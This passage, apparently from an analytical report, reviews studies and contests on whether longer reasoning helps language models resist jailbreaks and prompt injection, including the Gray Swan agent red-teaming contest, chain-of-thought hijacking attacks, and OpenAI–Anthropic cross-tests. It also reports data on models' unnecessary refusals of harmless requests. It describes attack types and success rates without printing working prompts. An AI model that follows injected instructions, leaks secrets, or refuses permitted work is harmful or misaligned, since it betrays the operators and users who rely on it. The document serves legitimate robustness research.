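The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The middle three levels hardly differed. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, an average over 20 successes would have a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value, and the gap between 11.0 and 22.6 would be about two standard errors. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

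The figures for transferred prompts are harder to compare. Level 1 was tested on prompts that had worked at levels 2 to 5, and level 5 on prompts that had worked at levels 1 to 4. Prompts that work against a model at high effort are probably stronger on average, so level 1 may have had the harder set. That would exaggerate the fall from 36% to 19%, though probably not by much, because the two sets shared 60 of their 80 prompts. From level 3 upwards the rate barely changed, and about one prompt in five still worked.

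An average of 11.0 attempts per success corresponds to a success rate of about 9% per attempt, and 22.6 attempts to about 4.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once 99% of the time at the lowest level and 90% of the time at the highest. Doubling the attacker's work is useful, especially against casual attackers, but the success rate remains far above the near-zero rates on the maths problems.

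### The replication on open models

Six months later, researchers from Princeton University, NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University repeated the experiment on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters (Wu, Xiang et al., 2025, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*). They complained that OpenAI had given few details of how it varied the amount of reasoning, so they used a published method called budget forcing. They set limits of 100 to 16,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that reaches the limit has to answer at once, and one that tries to stop early has to continue.

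The researchers ran three tests. In the prompt-injection test, the model had to carry out a task and ignore an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. In the prompt-extraction test, it had to avoid revealing a password in its instructions to a user who was trying to get it. In the third test, it had to refuse 450 harmful requests in 45 categories. Robustness is the share of cases in which the model responded correctly, so here a higher figure is better.

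| Test | What the researchers examined | Model | Robustness at 100 tokens | Robustness at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Final answer | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Prompt extraction | Final answer | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Harmful requests | Final answer | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |
| Prompt injection | Chain of thought | R1-Qwen-14B | about 90% | below 20% |

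The first two rows support OpenAI's claim with evidence from outside researchers who tested other developers' models. Longer reasoning generally made the open models better at resisting prompt injection and extraction, even without training on these attacks for the experiment. Wu and colleagues' explanation was that their prompts explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions or reveal secrets, and longer reasoning gave the models more time to notice and apply these rules.

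The models' refusal rates on harmful requests barely changed. Wu and colleagues suggested, as OpenAI had, that such requests are often ambiguous. Another possible reason is that many open models have had little training on safety policies and so have no clear rule to apply. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the twelve models included two STAR-1 models, which had been trained to reason from written policies. The requests also contained no jailbreaks, so there was less room for reasoning to help by detecting disguised harmful requests.

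In both studies, extra reasoning worked best when the prompt itself contained the rule. Neither study gave the model the text of a safety policy along with the harmful requests and then varied the amount of reasoning. That experiment would help show whether the models lacked a clear rule or whether reasoning doesn't help much with decisions about harm.

### When the chain of thought counts as output

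OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought, but many open models show theirs. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on the chain of thought alone, counting a failure if it contained the forbidden material, regardless of the final answer. This time, robustness fell as reasoning grew longer. For R1-Qwen-14B, it dropped from about 90% to below 20% on prompt injection and by roughly 60 percentage points on prompt extraction. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by between 20 and 40 points.

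The researchers explained the fall with a simple argument from probability. Suppose that certain tokens are malicious, for example because they reveal a password, and let *E*(*L*) be the event that at least one of them appears among the first *L* tokens. Any chain with a malicious token among its first 100 also has one among its first 101, so the probability of *E*(*L*) can never fall as *L* grows. If, in addition, every token carries a risk of at least *p*, whatever came before it, then

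Pr(*E*(*L*)) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

The formula is the same as for repeated jailbreak attempts, with tokens in place of attempts. If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000.

The first part of the argument is true of any text and doesn't show how fast the risk grows. The second part assumes that the risk never drops below *p*. A model that has recognised an attack and decided to refuse may have almost no chance of writing the password afterwards, and the total risk would then level off well below 100%. The steep declines measured in the experiments show that the risk often didn't level off this way in these models, but the formula doesn't imply those declines. A single malicious token is also a poor measure of harm when the danger lies in a complete set of instructions.

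Wu and colleagues pointed out that the harm from content appearing in a model's reasoning depends on the attack. A leaked password is a loss wherever it appears. Harmful instructions can be as useful in a visible chain of thought as in an answer. But someone who plants a prompt injection usually wants to change what the model finally does, so an injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no damage.

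Hiding the chain of thought removes most, but not all, of this risk. Models increasingly use tools such as search or email while reasoning, and a harmful action at that stage has consequences even if nobody reads the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, the robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They used a prompt to imitate tool use in models that lacked it, so the size of the effect in real products is unknown. They also cited a Gray Swan contest in which entrants exposed the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

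### Robustness before reasoning

OpenAI's tests with images suggested a different limit, which is that more reasoning cannot help much if the model has already misread the picture. The researchers tested a version of o1 on photographs with small alterations designed to make models misidentify the object. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on this model succeeded 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest level of inference-time compute shown.

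This led McDonald and colleagues, most of whom work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, to propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which is that extra computation helps more when the model's training data resembles the parts of the attacked input. A model has to interpret an input correctly before it can apply a rule to it, and training on altered images makes such images easier to interpret. Models that are already robust should therefore gain most from further reasoning.

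To test this, the researchers compared three related models with low, medium and high resistance to altered images. On 200 attacked photographs, reasoning before answering raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% in the least robust model, from 56% to 65.5% in the middle one and from 62% to 73% in the most robust. Two much larger models without special training gained 0.5 and 5 points. The gains are in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the differences between them are modest, since three percentage points is six photographs.

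In a second experiment, which showed a clearer gap, the researchers counted how many rounds of optimisation an attacker needed to force a wrong answer. Repeating a defensive instruction five times in the prompt raised the average from 25.4 rounds to 63.2 in the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 in the least robust. The repetition makes the model process more text, but it isn't reasoning in the usual sense. The researchers also tested a true reasoning model built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they hardened the component that processes images.

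Nearly all this evidence concerns images, and nobody knows how well it carries over to text jailbreaks. If it does carry over, there is less reason to expect longer reasoning to stop unforeseen attacks, because it would help most against attacks similar to those in training. That would also be another possible reason why o1-preview and o1-mini, given more reasoning effort, got better at resisting StrongREJECT's well-known jailbreaks, which may have resembled their training data, but not at resisting an attacker that could invent its own.

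### Whether reasoning changes the decision to refuse

All these experiments assume that a model uses its chain of thought to decide whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, examined this assumption in four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

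They first trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the model's final decision from its internal state at the first token of the chain of thought. The probe was right between 76% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, after adjusting for the different numbers of refusals and answers. A probe that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The internal state therefore contained information about the decision before the model had written any readable reasoning.

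A predictable decision may still depend on reasoning, just as a competent accountant's total is predictable but depends on the adding up. So the researchers also intervened. They cut each chain of thought off after the first 20%, had the model answer eight times from that point, and calculated

variation = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of answers that were refusals. The result is 1 if the model refuses half the time and 0 if it always does the same thing. The average was below 0.2 for every model, about what one would get if 95% of the answers agreed. The first fifth of the chain had usually settled the matter.

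Switching reasoning off left the models' usual decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where reasoning changed the decision, it did not make any of the four models better on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both types, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Letting the models reason for longer produced much the same pattern, and forcing them to continue past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

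Other researchers have also found that reasoning can make open models less safe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that switching reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers to 2,000 harmful prompts from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion-parameter one. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports higher attack success rates with reasoning in almost all the models tested.

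The result for gpt-oss-20b is the most relevant to OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment. More reasoning made it refuse more harmful prompts, as expected from the January 2025 study. But it also refused more harmless ones, so part of the apparent gain in robustness came from the model becoming more likely to refuse prompts in general. A benchmark such as StrongREJECT would measure only the increase in refusals of harmful prompts.

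Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found a larger role for reasoning. They took 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, had four open models write five chains of thought for each, and sampled five answers from every chain. Answers that followed the same chain were much more alike than answers to the same prompt after different chains, so what the model wrote in its chain affected whether it refused. They then examined 32 prompts for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first few sentences of the chain, sometimes only the first, usually determined whether the model refused. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became clear more gradually.

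The two studies are compatible. Ri and colleagues found that most decisions would have been the same without reasoning, while Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that a model might either refuse or comply with. Reasoning appears to matter mainly in such borderline cases, and a model trained to deliberate about policy may use more of its chain of thought to decide them. Both groups' main experiments used models with at most about 20 billion parameters, and Ri and colleagues acknowledged that much larger models might behave differently.

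### Attacks on reasoning and newer models

Some researchers have built jailbreaks that exploit the chain of thought. H-CoT, an attack from early 2025, reduced refusal rates from 98% to below 2% in its developers' tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues reported success rates of 94% to 100% against four commercial reasoning models. Against GPT-5-mini, they reported rates of 72%, 76% and 68% at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, but these differences could easily be due to chance in a sample of 50 requests.

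Two tests from 2026 varied the reasoning effort of newer OpenAI models under prompt injection, the kind of attack that reasoning had helped most against. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports that existing attacks succeeded substantially less often, but still sometimes worked, when the researchers replayed them on GPT-5.4-mini at medium effort. This was a static test, with attacks not adapted to that setting, and the researchers warned that other attacks might do better.

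*Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a much harder test, in which an attacking model had trained against GPT-5.6-Terra itself. Raising the target's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the attack success rate from 19.4% to 17.6% with one attempt and from 48.4% to 43.6% with ten. The attacker had trained only against the medium setting, which if anything should have made the high setting look better. The extra reasoning did help, but allowing nine more attempts raised the success rate far more than the higher effort lowered it.

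## Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the o-series in the 2025 agent contest

In early 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic in a contest. The targets included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with a chain of thought that users can switch on or off. The contest listed it both with and without reasoning, and listed OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort. Outsiders rarely get to see whether reasoning helps a model against human attackers, and the results for the two pairs were opposite.

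### Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives no score on StrongREJECT or any comparable jailbreak benchmark. Anthropic tested the model with prompts written by experts and by other models, including prompts that used known jailbreak methods, and had specialists hold hundreds of longer conversations with it. It ran all these tests both with and without extended thinking, its name for the chain of thought. The final answers violated its policies at similar rates either way, though the card doesn't give the rates.

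Anthropic didn't attribute any gain in jailbreak resistance to reasoning. It saw a possible risk in its decision to show users the chain of thought, because anecdotal evidence suggested that this might help people work out how to jailbreak the model. As a precaution, it trained a classifier to find harmful passages in the reasoning and encrypt them. Violations were rarer in the reasoning than in the final answers.

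With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor on Anthropic's internal tests, according to the card. With thinking on, it made only 31% fewer, so thinking raised the number of unnecessary refusals by about a quarter. Ri and colleagues later found that thinking also made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmless prompts.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resistance to prompt injection on 176 tasks in coding, web browsing and email, each containing an attack. The model avoided 74% of the attacks without safeguards and 88% with them. The safeguards were training against such attacks and classifiers that could halt the model mid-task. Anthropic didn't say how much each contributed, so the 88% can't be attributed to the model alone. It also didn't compare results with thinking on and off. In May 2025 it published figures from a larger test of about 600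 scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again scored 74% without safeguards, slightly more than the newer Claude Opus 4, at 71%, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 69%.

### OpenAI's figures for o3-mini and o1

OpenAI made a stronger claim for reasoning in the o3-mini system card, where it said deliberative alignment had brought the model level with the best results on certain benchmarks, including one for known jailbreaks.

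| Jailbreak test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production jailbreaks | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Augmented examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT (goodness@0.1) | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

StrongREJECT was the only test on which both small reasoning models outscored GPT-4o, although OpenAI wrote that both models improved on GPT-4o. On two of the other tests, o1-mini scored slightly below GPT-4o.

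Another group of tests in OpenAI's cards is closer to what the contest measured. Operators, the companies that build products on a model, give it instructions that their customers may try to talk it out of following. OpenAI used examples of conflicting messages to train o1 to obey system messages first, then the operator's messages, then the user's.

To test whether this had worked, OpenAI set up the model as a maths tutor. It was instructed, in a system message or an operator's message, not to give away the answer to a problem, and the user tried to trick it into revealing the answer. The score is the share of cases in which the model did not reveal it. In other tests, two messages conflicted directly, or the model had to protect a password or avoid a certain phrase. OpenAI published scores for GPT-4o with the o1 card in December 2024, and again with the o3-mini card in January 2025.

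| Test | GPT-4o, December | GPT-4o, January | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between system and user | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Conflict between operator and user | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Tutor, rule in system message | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Tutor, rule in operator's message | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Password, attack in operator's message | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
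| Phrase, attack in operator's message | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1 |

In December, o1 beat GPT-4o on the tutor test by 0.95 to 0.33, one of the largest gaps in either card. But OpenAI had trained o1 on the order of priority and had not yet done the same for GPT-4o. By January, GPT-4o had received this training and scored 0.62, closing almost half the gap even though it is not a reasoning model. It also caught up with o1 on conflicts between system and user messages. Reasoning may explain the rest of o1's lead on the tutor test, although the models differ in other ways too.

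### The contest

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the contest on Gray Swan's public arena from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the results. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a calendar or a database. The tools in the contest were simulated. One agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to make it reveal another patient's data.

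The contest had 44 target behaviours, released in four weekly waves. Participants tried to elicit some by talking to the agent directly and others through indirect prompt injection. The behaviours covered breaches of confidentiality, the pursuit of goals that conflicted with the agent's instructions, prohibited content and prohibited actions. Most of the contest therefore tested whether a model would keep to its operator's rules, more than whether it would give out dangerous information. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the page that set out the rules, one possible target was a homework helper that participants had to persuade to complete a whole assignment, which is very similar to OpenAI's tutor test.

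The 22 models appeared under code names, and anyone who tried to identify them risked disqualification. Participants had to write their attacks by hand. They made about 1.8 million attempts, which produced about 62,000 breaks (3.4%). The chats on the leaderboard also total 1.8 million, so an attempt here means a whole chat.

Automated judges first decided whether an attack had worked. For behaviours with a clear outcome, such as the use of a forbidden tool, a program checked the record. For others, three language models voted. A participant whose attack failed could appeal to a stronger reasoning model and then to a person at the UK institute. Appeals could correct wrongly rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, because participants had no reason to contest a success. Zou and colleagues found some wrongly accepted attacks in a sample they read. In one scenario, the agent had to knowingly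 overcharge for insulin, but participants won by deceiving it into thinking the price was fair. The researchers didn't estimate how common such errors were.

The contest wasn't wholly independent of the companies whose models it tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the $171,800 in prizes, and Gray Swan (2025) kept seven models anonymous in its first results at the developers' request. Zou and colleagues list Google DeepMind among the developers of the 22 models, but none of the 18 models named in their chart of contest results is Google's.

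### Success per chat

Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* gives the counts for each model. The last column of this table divides chats by breaks.

| Model | Breaks | Chats | Breaks per chat | Chats per break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 1,636 | 112,513 | 1.45% | 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1,942 | 120,639 | 1.61% | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 2,434 | 100,527 | 2.42% | 41 |
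| o3 | 361 | 14,724 | 2.45% | 41 |
| o1 | 2,082 | 81,610 | 2.55% | 39 |
| o3-mini, default effort | 3,083 | 72,932 | 4.23% | 24 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 3,039 | 64,180 | 4.74% | 21 |

Who developed a model mattered more than whether it reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no thinking mode, had a rate of 1.85%, lower than any OpenAI model's. OpenAI's larger models ranged only from 2.42% for GPT-4o to 2.58% for GPT-4.5, with the reasoning models o1 and o3 in between. The highest rate on the leaderboard was 6.48%, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

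On OpenAI's tutor test, o1 was far ahead of GPT-4o, but contest participants broke o1 slightly more often. The difference was 0.13 percentage points, which is less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. o3-mini scored twice as high as GPT-4o on StrongREJECT and was well ahead on both versions of the tutor test, but participants broke it 75% more often per chat than GPT-4o. The StrongREJECT result doesn't conflict with the contest, because StrongREJECT measures something different. The tutor test results are harder to reconcile with it, because that test measures whether a model obeys an operator while a user attacks it. OpenAI's simpler tests of conflicting messages, on which o3-mini was level with GPT-4o or slightly behind, predicted the contest results better.

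Anthropic's claims were more modest and closer to the contest results. It had reported that thinking made little difference to the rate of violations, and in the contest thinking lowered the rate by only about a tenth. But its prompt-injection figures are hard to compare with the contest's. Attacks succeeded in 12% of Anthropic's tasks with its protections on. In the contest, they succeeded in about 1.5% of chats but produced all 44 behaviours at least once in every model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

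The two entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ only in whether thinking was on, so comparing them isolates its effect. The break rate was lower with thinking, by about three standard errors. The two entries for o3-mini isolate the effect of reasoning effort in the same way, but the break rate was 12% higher at the higher setting, a difference of about four and a half standard errors. Taken at face value, these figures mean that reasoning makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet more robust and o3-mini less so.

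A likelier explanation is that the standard errors are too small. They are calculated as if chats were independent, but a participant who found a working attack would naturally try it on other models, and the 100 most successful participants made about three-quarters of all the breaks. The two o3-mini entries also had nearly the same number of breaks, and high effort had the worse rate because participants started 12% fewer chats with it. They may have found it slow and tried only attacks that had already worked elsewhere, though Gray Swan published nothing that would confirm this.

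The leaderboard also records when someone first broke each model on every behaviour in a wave. In three of the four waves, this happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet sooner with thinking on than with thinking off, by between one minute and three hours. In the last wave, the version with thinking lasted eight hours longer. These times depend on a few very good attackers and the order in which they attacked the models, but they don't suggest that thinking hindered those attackers much.

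### Free choice of targets and o3's late entry

Participants chose which models to attack and for how long, partly in response to the prize rules, so each model faced a different mix of people and attacks. A participant could score only once for each behaviour on each model, so there was no point in continuing to attack a model after breaking it on that behaviour. Part of the prize money was divided equally among breaks, which favoured easy targets, but a $300 bounty also went to the first person to break a model on all of a wave's behaviours. Someone who wanted a high place on the leaderboard had to attack nearly everything. Five people tied on 924 breaks, which is 44 behaviours times 21 models.

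A model's rate of breaks per chat reflects how much effort people put in before they succeeded or gave up. The model would look worse if beginners left it to experts, and better if many people wasted chats on it. If a participant developed an attack on one model and then copied it to a second, the second would also look weaker, even if the two were equally robust.

This last problem is most serious for o3, which joined in the final days. A participant first broke all of a wave's behaviours on o3 on 4 April, and by the morning of 6 April this had happened for all four waves. By then participants had spent nearly four weeks refining their attacks on other models. Zou and colleagues warned that the late entry might have inflated the attack success rate against o3, which is 2.9% in their chart. The leaderboard's figure is lower, possibly because the leaderboard stayed open after the contest.

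### Replaying the same attacks on every model

Replaying fixed attacks avoids the problem of choice, because every model then faces the same ones. Zou and colleagues did this in two ways.

The researchers used the contest's successful attacks to build a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). They filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge, then took up to five for each combination of behaviour and model. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. With one query per behaviour, the models violated their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

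These rates are much higher than the contest's because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, and it counts behaviours instead of chats. If each attack had a one in five chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 89% of the time. The benchmark's rates are a good estimate of what someone with a collection of proven attacks could have done in mid-2025, but they don't reliably indicate what a new attacker would achieve alone.

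The best models have since done better on this test. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's later results, gives attack success rates against Claude Mythos Preview of 0.6% with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. The researchers planned to publish the test cases and keep only a leaderboard private. Gray Swan also gave the sponsoring companies, including Anthropic, the full set of attacks from the contest. Part of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with these attacks.

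In the second exercise, Zou and colleagues took attacks that had worked on each of 14 models and tried them on all the others. For each model, the table gives the average success rate of attacks from the other 13, with every source model weighted equally.

| Model attacked | Average success of attacks from other models | Breaks per chat in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15% | 2.45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 15% | 1.45% |
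| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 18% | 1.61% |
| o1 | 24% | 2.55% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 2.42% |
| o3-mini, default effort | 42% | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 43% | 4.74% |

o3 does much better here than in the contest. It is level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well ahead of GPT-4o, which supports the view that its late entry had made it look weak. The replay may be somewhat too kind to it, though, because participants had had little time to adjust their attacks to o3. o1 also moves ahead of GPT-4o, as it had in other tests that used the same attacks on both models.

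High effort made almost no difference for o3-mini, so its worse result in the contest probably came from the way people attacked it. For Claude, thinking made a small difference on average, but a direct comparison of its two modes suggests a larger one. Attacks found with thinking on worked about equally well in both modes, succeeding 37% of the time with thinking on and 36% with it off. Attacks found with thinking off succeeded 42% of the time with it off, but only 23% with it on.

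The attacks in this exercise succeeded only 31% to 60% of the time, even when replayed against the model on which participants had found them. Some of the original successes must have been lucky, and the contest's judges may have wrongly counted others as successes. An attacker who knows a working attack may still need several tries, and a tester who replays each attack once will miss some that work.

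### Capability and inference compute

In their abstract, Zou and colleagues report limited correlation between a model's robustness and its size, capability or inference-time compute. In the version published at NeurIPS, they call the correlation minimal. If this is right, developers can't expect attacks to stop working simply because models become more capable or reason for longer.

The researchers compared 19 models' average vulnerability to replayed attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable. The researchers put more weight on the exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust, and o4-mini was much more robust than o3-mini although the two were similarly capable.

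With so few models, the 95% interval around −0.31 runs from about −0.67 to +0.17, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is greater because many of the models came from the same few developers. Still, the exceptions show that capability alone is not enough to predict robustness. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported a similar result from a later contest.

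Zou and colleagues call the evidence on inference compute inconclusive in the body of their paper, which is more cautious than the abstract. Thinking gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a marginal improvement, and more effort gave o3-mini a negligible one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was no more robust than Google's earlier non-reasoning models, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models are different. The other two comparisons each test one change of setting on one model, and their results differ.

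The o3-mini result is still awkward for OpenAI because, in the company's own controlled study, reasoning helped most when the prompt stated the rule the model had to follow, as it did for the agents in the contest. But that study used o1-preview and o1-mini, and its tests with explicit rules relied on automated attacks, so skilled people may have found weaknesses that extra reasoning doesn't repair. To separate these explanations, Gray Swan would have had to assign participants to reasoning levels at random, much as OpenAI rotated its forty red-teamers.

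## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. That spring, OpenAI had released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both companies with their own jailbreak figures. The tests let each company check the other's figures. They supported the good results reported for o3 and the Claude models, but the two companies' tests of o4-mini gave different results.

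### OpenAI's figures for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI (2025) again credited deliberative alignment in its April system card for the two models, saying the method lets them reason about OpenAI's safety policies when a prompt may be unsafe. It measured the models' resistance to known jailbreaks and repeated the tutor test, in which a user tries to trick a model acting as a maths tutor into giving away an answer.

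| Test | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | 0.97 | 1 | 0.99 |
| StrongREJECT (share of safe responses) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Challenging refusal test | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Tutor, rule in system message | 1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Tutor, rule in operator's message | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

On both jailbreak tests, the new models scored about the same as o1, which had little room left to improve. The StrongREJECT scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier cards because OpenAI changed the metric. In February, o1 scored 0.87 on goodness@0.1, which counts only the worst responses. In April, OpenAI reported the share of all responses that did not violate its policies, and o1 scored 0.97. That share is normally higher, so the rise doesn't show that o1 had become more robust. OpenAI also left GPT-4o out of the April comparison, so the card doesn't show whether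 the earlier StrongREJECT gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models remained.

The tutor test revealed a weakness in o4-mini that the jailbreak tests did not. With the rule in the system message, o4-mini withheld the answer 69% of the time, compared with 91% for o3. OpenAI commented that smaller models usually follow instructions less well. On harmless prompts that touch on safety, however, o4-mini complied 81% of the time, compared with 84% for o3 and 86% for o1, so it was not simply more permissive than o3.

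### Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic published no StrongREJECT score when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives scores for all three models, each with thinking off and on. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote the jailbreaks, using various techniques. Anthropic counted a question as a failure if any jailbreak worked. It ran the test without its ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards it had introduced for Opus 4.

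The percentages match whole numbers of questions out of the 313 in the public benchmark, so Anthropic evidently used the full set.

| Model | Questions with a successful jailbreak, thinking off | Questions with a successful jailbreak, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.95% (100) | 10.22% (32) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.21% (57) | 2.24% (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.71% (21) | 2.24% (7) |

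With thinking on, the two Sonnet models failed about two-thirds less often, and Opus 4 almost 90% less often. Each row compares a model with itself, while OpenAI's cards compare different models, so these results are clearer evidence that reasoning helps against known jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had trained the models with human feedback, Constitutional AI and character training, so reasoning can apparently help a model resist jailbreaks without OpenAI's method. Anthropic cautioned that the results apply only to the jailbreaks in the test.

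Anthropic's other tests suggest that the improvement on StrongREJECT did not come from refusing more of everything. On plain harmful requests, thinking cut the share of harmful responses from 2.08% to 1.06% for Opus 4 and from 1.41% to 0.60% for Sonnet 4. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, it also cut the refusal rate, from 0.12% to 0.02% for Opus 4 and from 0.43% to 0.03% for Sonnet 4. These harmless requests were easy, though; one was about how to store ammunition safely at home. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer of them with thinking on, whereas in its own system card thinking had led to more unnecessary refusals. The two tests must have used different prompts or criteria, and thinking might have made the new models refuse more often too if the harmless requests had been harder.

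o3's score of 0.97 and Opus 4's failure rate of 2.24% look similar, but they have different denominators. OpenAI's figure implies that about 3% of responses were unsafe. If failures were independent, twenty attacks on one question would succeed at least once 46% of the time, and by Anthropic's method o3 would fail on nearly half the questions. In practice failures cluster on a few weak questions, so the true figure would be lower. The attacks differed as well. Nobody could tell from the two cards which company's models were more robust, which made a shared test useful.

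### The terms of the exchange

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested o3 and o4-mini, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3, because its testing tools did not support that model well. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore mainly reflect the models' own training, and are weaker evidence of how easily someone could misuse the finished products, ChatGPT and Claude.

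Both companies used existing tests. In its report on the Claude models, OpenAI (2025) said it had run its internal evaluations with minimal changes, and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them. It knew its own models better than Anthropic's and had different access to the two sets of models. The German technology site heise pointed out in *Jailbreak or drug lab?* that the companies' procedures differed too much for their reports to be directly comparable.

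### Misgraded answers on StrongREJECT

OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 StrongREJECT questions on subjects that its policies prohibit. OpenAI put each question to every model in roughly 20 variations, using techniques such as translation, distracting instructions and disguised wording, and scored the results by goodness@0.1.

Both companies' reasoning models were far more robust than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though every reasoning model failed at least a few times. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the responses that the autograder had marked as failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of this gap.

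The autograder usually made mistakes when a model refused a request politely or indirectly. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to keep certain groups out of his apartments. Sonnet 4 said that it would not help him discriminate and then suggested lawful criteria, and the autograder marked this as successful resistance. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and explained that he had to apply them equally to everyone, but never said that it was refusing. The autograder marked this as a failure, although the answer did not help the landlord discriminate.

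In other cases, a model seemed to comply but gave only harmless content. When asked for sites offering free video downloads, for example, the model named only legal ones. OpenAI found both kinds of error in every model's results, but more often in those for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

A small number of such errors can move goodness@0.1 a long way. With 20 responses to a question, the worst 10% is two responses. If a model answers safely all 20 times but the autograder gives one answer a 0, the score for that question falls from 1 to 0.5. Ten errors of this kind, spread over ten of the 60 questions, lower the benchmark score by

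10 × 0.5 / 60 ≈ 0.083

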